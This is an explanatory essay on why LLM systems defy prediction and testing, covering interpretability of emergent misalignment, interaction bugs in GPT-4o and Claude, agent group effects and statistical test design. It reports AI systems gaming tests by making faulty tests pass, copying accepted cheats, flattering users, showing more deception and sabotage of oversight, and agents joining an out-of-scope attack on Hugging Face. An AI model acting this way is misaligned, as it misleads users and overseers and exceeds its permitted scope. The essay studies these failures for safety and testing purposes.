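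*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the fine-tuning earlier usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Haseeb and Tahir found high rates of misalignment in a model with only 3 billion parameters, so size can't be the only factor. A developer can't use the idea of a villainous persona to predict which model will be affected or how much training it will take.

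### Prediction or hindsight?

Wang and colleagues tried to use their explanation to predict which models were misaligned. Among the models they examined, the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned. The test wasn't fully independent, because they had already used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features.

The researchers also mixed bad data with good. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Visible misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A rise in the feature's activity could therefore be a useful early warning of bad data. But a developer who saw it couldn't tell whether the model would ever misbehave, since the activity also rose in models that passed the test.

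A stronger result came from a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. It too scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Researchers had found the feature by studying one problem, and it gave a sign of a different one.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a network's activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards. On held-out questions, the predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness. The method needed the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it could not make predictions before fine-tuning. It also relied on 150 random directions in the network without identifying what they represented, so it predicted part of the behaviour but did not explain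 it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) come closest to finding unknown problems. They compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into the models, including emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues admit that their task was easier, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could reproduce it at will.

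Researchers have used explanations of a network's internals to predict some things on new inputs, such as when a neuron will fire and what will happen if they replace a few attention heads. But they have mostly explained surprising behaviour only after somebody had found it by other means. For example, nobody used a network's internals to foresee emergent misalignment.

Leading companies have adjusted their plans accordingly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks completely. The team now concentrates on monitoring models for misbehaviour that doesn't show in their written reasoning, and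 on finding the causes of incidents.

An airline that fine-tunes an open model on old customer conversations could already use some of these methods. By comparing the network before and after fine-tuning, the airline might find that the conversations had made a rude or deceptive character more active, which would be a good reason to check the data. It couldn't learn from the comparison whether the assistant will apply the refund rules correctly to a question no customer has asked before.

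## Why do parts that work alone go wrong together?

The airline's assistant can give bad answers even when its training signals, serving software and prompt each pass their own tests. One reason is an interaction effect, where the effect of one change depends on whether another is present.

Suppose the airline makes two changes to the assistant's prompt. One limits answers to 50 words, and the other tells the assistant to list every exception before it states the refund. The table gives made-up figures for the share of answers that omit the refund amount or get it wrong.

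| | No word limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refund first | 2% | 3% |
| Exceptions first | 2% | 12% |

The word limit alone adds one percentage point to the error rate and the new order alone adds nothing, so an engineer who added the two effects would expect a rate of 3%. With both changes, the rate is 12%, because the assistant runs out of words before it reaches the amount. The interaction effect is the difference between the actual and expected rates, 9 points. In general, it is y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀, where y₀₀ is the error rate with neither change, y₁₀ and y₀₁ are the rates with one change each, and y₁₁ is the rate with both.

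Looking for interactions quickly becomes impractical. Testing 20 changes one at a time takes 20 tests, but the changes form 190 pairs and 1,048,576 combinations in all. At an hour per combination, testing them all would take about 120 years.

Programmers of conventional software face just as many combinations, as with the WordPress plugins, but they can often rule out most of them by reasoning from the modules' contracts. That rarely works for an LLM. Every line of a prompt passes through the same weights, and every reward signal adjusts those weights, so nobody can assume two changes are independent.

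### Changing anything changes everything

Before LLMs existed, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google summed up this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). During training, a model learns how much to rely on each input given all the others, so changing one input may change the best weights for the rest. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can have the same effect. The slogan is an exaggeration, because many changes have only tiny effects elsewhere, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

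Even improving one part can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues point out that combinations of models often work well because the models make different mistakes. Suppose models A, B and C each answer ten yes-or-no questions, and the majority decides. A is wrong on questions 1 and 2, B on 3 and 4, and C on 5 and 6. Each scores 80%, but the majority is always right. A developer then improves A until it is wrong only on question 3. A's score rises to 90%, but A and B now both get question 3 wrong, so the majority's score falls from 100% to 90%.

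A model can also come to depend on another part's faults. If a program always underestimates delays by ten minutes, a model trained on its output learns to compensate. If an engineer then corrects the program without retraining the model, the model's output becomes wrong.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, reached a similar conclusion by studying accidents. She wrote in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is "a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) gives the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping centre but is safe to fire only in the desert. Likewise, a refund tool that always pays exactly the amount specified is reliable, but it is dangerous if the model calling it specifies the wrong amount.

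According to Leveson, engineers who study parts separately assume that separation doesn't distort the property they care about, and that the interactions between parts are fully known and fairly simple. This is consistent with Ashby, who also required the observer to know how the parts connect. Leveson objects that people who run hospitals or air traffic seldom know this. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three incidents in which they didn't know it either.

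### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI improves ChatGPT by testing many small adjustments to its training separately, then combining them in one model. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that changed how it used customer feedback, memory and recent data. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

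According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change to the model had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made it more sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

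Two new training signals could together encourage flattery when neither does so alone, even if their scores simply add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If only one new signal is added, the honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher overall, so training encourages honesty. If both are added, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, so training encourages flattery.

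OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday the sycophancy was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

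OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it could have missed a single change that caused most of the flattery, even though each change reportedly looked beneficial alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no sycophancy scores for the separate changes, so an interaction between the changes is plausible but unproven.

### Three bugs in serving Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to these bugs in its serving software:

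| Bug | Began | Effect | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts | 4 September |
| Server settings | 25 August | Produced out-of-place tokens, such as Thai characters in English answers | 2 September |
| Token selection | 26 August | Sometimes dropped the most probable token | 4 September |

The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, the bug affected 16%. The change would presumably have been harmless without the bug, so almost all of the increase of about 15 percentage points came from the interaction between the two. A customer's follow-up requests also tended to go to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

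The history of the token-selection bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. In August 2025, engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

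But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The symptoms also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic reversed the update and later switched to an exact method.

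Removing the workaround did harm only in combination with the faulty approximate method, so the two clearly interacted. The wrong server settings overlapped with the other two bugs but had no known connection with either.

The overlap still slowed the diagnosis. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Engineers did not open an investigation until late August. Anthropic later developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

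### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar experience in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes, all in the product around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the interface appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had measured the trade-off correctly, but Anthropic misjudged which side users would prefer, so the problem did not come from an interaction between parts.

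On 26 March, Anthropic released code to delete a model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The code was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

The code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The bug came from the interaction between Claude Code's management of the conversation, Anthropic's programming interface and the model's reasoning feature. When Anthropic later ran an automated review with the code from all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened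 to suppress the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

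Anthropic says that the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, but its published result doesn't establish that they interacted. Removing the instruction from the full prompt compares y₁₁ with y₀₁, which shows that the instruction does harm when the other changes are present. To show an interaction, Anthropic would also have to test the instruction without the other changes, where it might do just as much harm.

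InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the three changes as unrelated, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any of them made another worse. Because they affected different users on different dates, together they looked like one broad decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but its evaluations and its staff's own use of the product did not at first reproduce the problems. InfoQ also reports an outside analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first.

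### Ordinary bugs and missing tests

A sceptic could blame all of this on ordinary bugs and gaps in testing. That fully explains the wrong server settings and fits the GPT-4o update quite well. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the release, and one good test of the finished model would probably have exposed the flattery, whether it came from one change or several.

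The same is true of the prompt line, which Anthropic caught once it used broader evaluations. To find out whether a release is safe, a company needs to test only the combination of changes it ships, rather than a million possible ones. It needs to test the others mainly to find out which change caused a problem.

The reasoning-deletion bug is less clear-cut. A tester could have thought to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it for several turns. But in most sessions on Anthropic's own computers, the display experiment would have hidden the result.

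The sceptical reading is least convincing for the token-selection bug. Even a finished release runs under many conditions, and this fault appeared only with certain batch sizes, model configurations and neighbouring operations. Nobody could have tested them all. But it was an ordinary compiler bug, unrelated to learned weights, and conventional software has interactions just as bad. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code was still in its system.

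The model made the bugs harder to notice. A payment program that drops a digit will soon produce an obviously wrong total, but an LLM that loses its best next token usually outputs another plausible one. The answer is still fluent and may be right.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The interacting parts can also be whole agents that read one another's writing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments to study whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Vaid registered the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played.

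Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents were told not to write code specially to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. It cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

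When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of their earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In a further experiment, Vaid wrote the shared file in advance and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it:

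| Model | No cheat in the file | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test.

Vaid traced some cheating that looked like a group effect to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and were not given it.

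Rejecting a cheat helped, but many agents still cheated after seeing it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a working method. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still read the code.

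Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated every time. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Part of that gap may be because agents with cheating neighbours were more often in networks or rounds where cheating was already common, so the experiments with planted files are better evidence of cause. On a different problem, no agent copied the planted cheat in 3,055 submissions.

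Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate in the networks to 12%, instead of 30%. They worked much less well once the system had approved a cheat. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning about an approved one.

All of the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks begin in ordinary use. At least one serious case has occurred outside an experiment of this kind. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate. They then joined an attack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face, although they had recognised that the attack was out of scope.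 METR attributed this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their peers.

### A bias that no agent starts with

A group can acquire a preference that its members don't show when researchers test them alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two random agents each picked a letter from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing them if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five turns, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. Every group settled on a single letter.

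All the letters were equally good in principle, but the groups favoured some over others, even when the agents' first choices showed no significant preference. The researchers looked for the reason in a simpler game with two letters, M and Q. Agents almost always kept their letter after a match and almost always switched after a mismatch. The bias appeared at the third choice. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time, though the two rates would have been equal if agents had treated the letters alike. Agents therefore matched on M slightly more often than on Q, and each match reinforced M.

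The source of the group's bias was therefore in each agent from the start. The researchers' first test missed it because it covered only agents with no history. By Ashby's standard the test was incomplete, because an agent's memory is part of its input.

### Predicting a group from one agent

Researchers can meet Ashby's requirement for a game this simple. A model that chooses between two words and remembers five turns has only 1,365 possible memories. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory. Simulations that used these probabilities closely matched groups of real LLM agents, and equations based on the same probabilities predicted what very large groups would do.

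Group size made a big difference. For one pair of words, groups of Llama agents reversed the individual preference only when they had at least six members, so a trial with five would have missed the reversal. But larger groups were also more predictable. For another pair, the share of GPT-4o groups that chose the favoured word rose from 63% to nearly 100% as the groups grew.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that an even shorter description was often enough. They showed an agent a list of other agents' opinions on a subject with two sides and asked which side it supported. For nearly all of the combinations of nine models and 100 subjects, this formula fitted the answers well:

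P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

P is the chance that the agent supports the first side. The number m is the share of agents on that side minus the share on the other, so it runs from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures the agent's own leaning.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. If the group is evenly split, the agent supports the first side 60% of the time, so a group that starts evenly split tends to settle on that side. But if 90% of the others support the second side, m is −0.8 and the agent supports the first side only 6% of the time. A group of 50 that starts this way will stay on the second side for a long time, with about 48 members supporting the side that each would be less likely to choose alone. When β is 2, this can happen only if h is between −0.27 and 0.27. If the leaning is stronger, the group returns to the side its members lean towards.

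The researchers checked such predictions by starting groups on the wrong side, and the formula correctly predicted which subjects groups would stay wrong on and which they would recover on. In another test, which used one subject, they added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group changed sides and did not change back after the 35 left. The formula also predicted, fairly accurately on average, how many such agents it would take to make a group change sides.

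De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual agents doesn't guarantee a safe group. Their results are also encouraging, because they predicted the group's behaviour from measurements of one agent at a time. Those measurements had to include the pressure that a group would apply. However, the agents in these experiments only picked a side from a list. They couldn't argue, remember earlier rounds or use tools, and "misaligned" here means contrary to the group's usual preference, not necessarily harmful.

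### When agents have real work to do

Tests of a single agent are a useful but incomplete guide to how it will perform in a team on realistic tasks, because nobody can list every message, file and piece of code that its teammates might send it. Wu and colleagues gave 19 models 240 tasks and, for each model, counted only the tasks it could solve alone when it had all the facts. They then put the model in a team with a scripted teammate that caused trouble, for instance by withholding a fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Scores were 20 to 47 points lower than in a team where the scripted teammate behaved well.

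General ability predicted much of a model's score as a teammate, but models of nearly equal ability differed by up to 11 points. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. But strong results with one difficult teammate sometimes didn't hold in larger teams, where collective pressure led to more unsafe approvals. The researchers designed the tasks to cause trouble, so the drops don't measure how often ordinary teamwork fails.

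*TeamBench* (2026), which tested 13 models, also found that individual ability matters. The benefit of working in a team depended strongly on how well a model did alone, and teams rarely beat single agents on average. Agents assigned to verify the others' work accepted many failing submissions.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a case in which tests of single agents gave almost no indication of which models would do well in groups. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. Each agent held some facts that the others lacked, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong choice. With every model, a single agent given all the facts was right close to 100% of the time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, while groups on the other Claude models were right only 17% to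 36% of the time.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code an identical name. In another, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. Some sent requests as often as 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Retrying quickly makes sense for an agent that has the system to itself, but it overloads the system when every other agent does the same.

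The sceptical reading applies to some of these results too. Vaid found much of the contagion by showing a prepared file to one agent at a time, so a developer could have found it the same way. An airline could put a colleague's approved but improper refund in a customer's file and see whether its assistant copies the mistake. The flooded queue, however, depends on how many agents are running. The airline could prevent that failure with a conventional limit on how often each assistant may send a request, but testing one assistant wouldn't show that the limit is needed.

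## How do you test software whose answers vary?

A conventional test runs a program once and compares the result with a stored answer. This works for the code that limits how often an assistant may send requests, but not for the assistant itself. The assistant can word a correct reply in thousands of ways, and it can get the same request right on one run and wrong on the next. Engineers therefore need other ways to recognise a correct answer, and they have to run each test enough times to estimate how often the assistant gives one.

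### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. For `sort`, a few lines of code can check that the output is in ascending order and has the same numbers as the input. For many other programs, nobody can write such a check, or writing it would take as much work as writing the program. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

Suppose an airline's assistant can cancel bookings and issue refunds. A customer asks it to cancel K7Q2, a £240 booking for one passenger. The airline charges a cancellation fee of £30 per passenger, so the correct refund is £210. A test that required the exact reply "We've refunded £210 to your card" would reject "You'll get £210 back", which is just as good. Engineers instead combine several checks that each cover part of the job.

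### What ordinary code can check

The simplest tests check format. The assistant requests a refund by sending structured data to the payment system, and a test can inspect that data. In the code below, `assert` makes the test fail if the condition after it is false.

```
request = refund_request(conversation)
assert request.booking == "K7Q2"
assert request.currency == "GBP"
assert is_number(request.amount)
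```

Other checks use invariants, which are conditions that must hold for every booking. A property-based test generates many inputs at random and checks the invariants on each one:

```
for booking in random_bookings(500):
    result = run_assistant("Cancel my booking and refund me.", booking)
    assert 0 <= result.total_refunded <= booking.fare
    assert result.number_of_refunds <= 1
```

Nobody has to work out the correct refund for each of 500 bookings, but an assistant that refunded £1 every time would pass the test. When a case fails, property-based tools usually look for a simpler case that also fails, such as the same booking with fewer passengers. With an LLM, a simplified case may pass by luck, so the tool has to run each one several times.

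A stronger check looks at the airline's database after the conversation:

```
assert after.status("K7Q2") == "cancelled"
assert after.refunds("K7Q2") == [210.00]
assert after.all_other_records == before.all_other_records
```

The last line catches side effects, such as cancelling another customer's flight. The test accepts any wording and any sequence of steps that ends in the right state. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, computes results from the final state wherever it can and uses models as graders only for language.

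Someone still has to work out the right final state for each task, and can get it wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance, describes how errors in the answer key of τ-bench, the airline benchmark, made agents look overconfident. If an agent was sure of a correct answer that the key marked as wrong, the test counted this as a confident mistake. Removing the faulty tasks improved almost every agent's score for predicting its own success.

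### Comparing related requests

A metamorphic test needs no answer key. It changes a request in a way that should have a known effect, then compares the two results:

| Change to the request | Effect on the refund |
|---|---|
| Reword it | None |
| Change the customer's name | None |
| Book two passengers at the same fare instead of one | Doubles |
| Cancel an hour before departure instead of a week before | Must not increase |

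For the third row, the test would be:

```
one = refund_for(passengers=1)
two = refund_for(passengers=2)
assert two == 2 * one
```

If the assistant refunds £210 for one passenger and £450 for two, the engineer can tell, without looking up the rules, that at least one refund is wrong. The assistant probably deducted the fee only once for the two passengers. But an assistant that never refunded anything would pass all four tests, so the tests can't replace the database check.

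A single failure after a change of wording may be bad luck, so the engineer should run each wording many times and compare the success rates. If the assistant is right on 48 of 50 runs with the original wording and 35 of 50 with the new one, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends property-based and metamorphic tests as a foundation for testing agents, because they check for relations that should hold on every run rather than for exact outputs. It adds that no complete framework yet manages variation across prompts, models, tools, memory and the outside world.

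### Models as graders

The assistant may refund £210 correctly but tell the customer to expect £240. Checking free text for such mistakes takes a person or another model. A test of this kind consists of the reply and an instruction to the grader:

> The airline refunded £210 to the customer's original card. It will arrive within seven days. Does the reply contradict either fact? Answer yes or no, and quote any sentence that does.

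Asking a narrow question and supplying the facts makes the grader's job easier than asking whether the reply is good. Graders still make many mistakes, and combining several graders helps less than people might expect. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) measures how often a panel of models choosing between two options picks the wrong one by majority vote. It also develops a risk score that estimates which verdicts are least reliable, without needing the right answers. The score rises when the panel is uncertain, when a grader's confidence doesn't fit the other graders' votes, and when changes such as swapping the order of the options would shift the votes.

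| Benchmark | Graders | Majority wrong | Majority wrong in the half with the lowest risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferred answers) | 17 | 34% | 20% |
| HaluEval (made-up facts) | 6 | 19% | 8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 17 | 23% | 6% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37% | 24% |
| LLMEval² (answer quality) | 5 | 21% | 16% |

If five graders were each wrong 20% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 6% of the time. But real graders have often learned from similar data and share biases, so they can agree on a wrong answer. The risk score is useful for choosing which verdicts a person should review, but on some benchmarks a substantial share of the "safe" half was still wrong. The last two rows are less certain because their test sets had only 83 and 40 items.

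Developers often report how frequently a grader agrees with people. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.3% of 300 examples. But high agreement doesn't guarantee that a grader can catch mistakes. If 92% of an assistant's replies are fine, a grader that approves every reply will agree with people 92% of the time.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) uses the net detection rate, which avoids this problem. It is the share of real failures that the grader flags, minus the share of good conversations that it flags by mistake. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that approves everything or guesses at random scores 0. Meta had used a set of graders for over a year, and its separate parts all looked acceptable. When auditors first measured how well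 the set detected failures that were the model's fault, its net detection rate was −0.022, no better than chance. After repeated audits and corrections, the rate reached 0.55.

Meta judged conversations more accurately by combining models with human reviewers. A model and a human reviewer each judged whether a conversation had completed the customer's task, and the reviewer did not see the model's verdict. If they disagreed, a stronger reviewer decided. For one agent, the model alone was right 75.6% of the time, people alone 67.9%, and the combination 82.1%. For another, the figures were 75.0%, 75.0% and 81.7%. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the figures show that human reviewers also make mistakes.

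Graders can also gather their own evidence, such as by looking up the booking. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of this approach, found uneven gains on benchmarks of human preferences. For voice agents, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that models and people differed most on safety, and that no grader was best on every measure. An airline should therefore validate its grader separately for each thing it measures.

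### Simulated customers

A refund conversation can take several turns, so a test also needs someone to play the customer. Replaying a customer's messages from an earlier conversation can fail badly, because the new assistant may ask different questions. Suppose the old assistant asked "Is that the Friday flight?" and the customer replied "Yes". If the new assistant asks "Would you like a voucher instead of a refund?", the replayed "Yes" counts as accepting the voucher.

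Luo and Gao use a model to simulate the customer, adapting the original customer's messages to the new conversation. The simulated customer must make every request the original made and no others. It answers questions only from recorded facts, and otherwise says it doesn't know. Luo and Gao recommend first running it repeatedly against an unchanged agent to check that the scores stay stable before using it for testing. They don't consider it equivalent to real customers, who may be vague or deliberately difficult.

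### From pass or fail to a success rate

Once an engineer can judge each run, they must decide how many runs to require. A team might release a new version, or build, if at least 18 of 20 runs succeed. A build with a true success rate of 90% passes this test only 68% of the time, while one with a rate of 80% passes 21% of the time. Programmers often rerun a flaky test until it passes, which makes weak builds more likely to be released. With up to three attempts at the 20-run test, the 80% build has a 50% chance of passing.

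More runs make the decision more reliable. Requiring 170 successes in 200 runs would pass the 90% build 99% of the time and the 80% build about 4% of the time. Smaller differences need far more runs. To compare two versions with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). Telling 90% from 80% takes about 200 runs per version, but telling 90% from 87% takes about 1,770.

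Grader mistakes increase this number. Suppose a grader flags 70% of failures and wrongly flags 15% of successes, for a net detection rate of 0.55, the same as Meta's grader. If the true failure rate rises from 10% to 13%, the share of conversations it flags rises only from 20.5% to 22.2%. Detecting that change takes about 9,700 runs per version. Improving the grader may therefore save more money than any other change to the test.

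**Paired comparisons** reduce the number of runs. The engineer gives both versions the same tasks and looks only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. The number of tasks needed is roughly 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)², where d is the share of all tasks on which the versions differ. If the old version alone succeeds on 5% of tasks and the new version alone on 2%, d is 7% and about 610 tasks are enough to detect the three-point drop. The saving depends on the two versions usually succeeding and failing on the same tasks. If their results were unrelated, d would be about 20% and pairing would save nothing.

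Testers can also save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, one of the methods in *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for statistical tests of agents. To decide whether a build's success rate is 90% or 80%, the tester keeps a running total, adding 0.69 for each failure and subtracting 0.12 for each success. The tester rejects the build if the total reaches 2.77 and accepts it if the total falls to −1.56. Four failures in a row are enough to reject it, and 14 successes in a row to accept it. These limits keep the risk of rejecting a 90% build to about 5% and the risk of accepting an 80% build to about 20%. The test takes about 40 runs on average, compared with about 70 for a test of fixed length. The tester has to choose the limits in advance, because stopping an ordinary test whenever the results look good makes its error rates much higher than intended.

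Running many tests also produces false alarms. If an airline makes 20 independent comparisons at 5% significance and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. A stricter limit for each comparison lowers that chance, but detecting a real change then requires more runs.

Official guidance supports this approach in general terms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends using power analysis, the kind of calculation above, to choose the number of test items, and reporting the uncertainty of the results. It covers automated tests of models and leaves the additional problems of testing agents to other documents.

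In its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations testing finished applications to set their pass marks beforehand, so that they can't move them after seeing the results. It also recommends strict limits for severe harms, where even one failure requires investigation. An airline might apply such a limit to refunds paid to the wrong person, though passing every test wouldn't prove that the application never makes this mistake.

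IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. That is enough to find common problems but not to detect small declines. With 200 prompts and a success rate of 90%, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

### More runs or more tasks?

Running 100 tasks ten times each produces 1,000 results, but they contain less information about future customers than 1,000 different tasks would. The uncertainty has two sources: some tasks are harder than others, and results vary between runs of the same task. If B is the variance between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of a task, the standard error of the average score for n tasks with k runs each is

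√[(B + W/k) / n]

More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose an assistant always succeeds on 80% of the tasks customers bring and succeeds half the time on the other 20%. Its overall success rate is 90%, with B = 0.04 and W = 0.05.

| Test | Total runs | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 3.0 |
| 100 tasks, 10 times each | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 100 tasks, 100 times each | 10,000 | 2.0 |
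| 1,000 tasks, once each | 1,000 | 0.9 |

The engineer can't get the standard error below 2 points by repeating the same 100 tasks, because those tasks may be easier or harder than the ones customers will bring. Testing with a hundred rewordings of one question has the same weakness.

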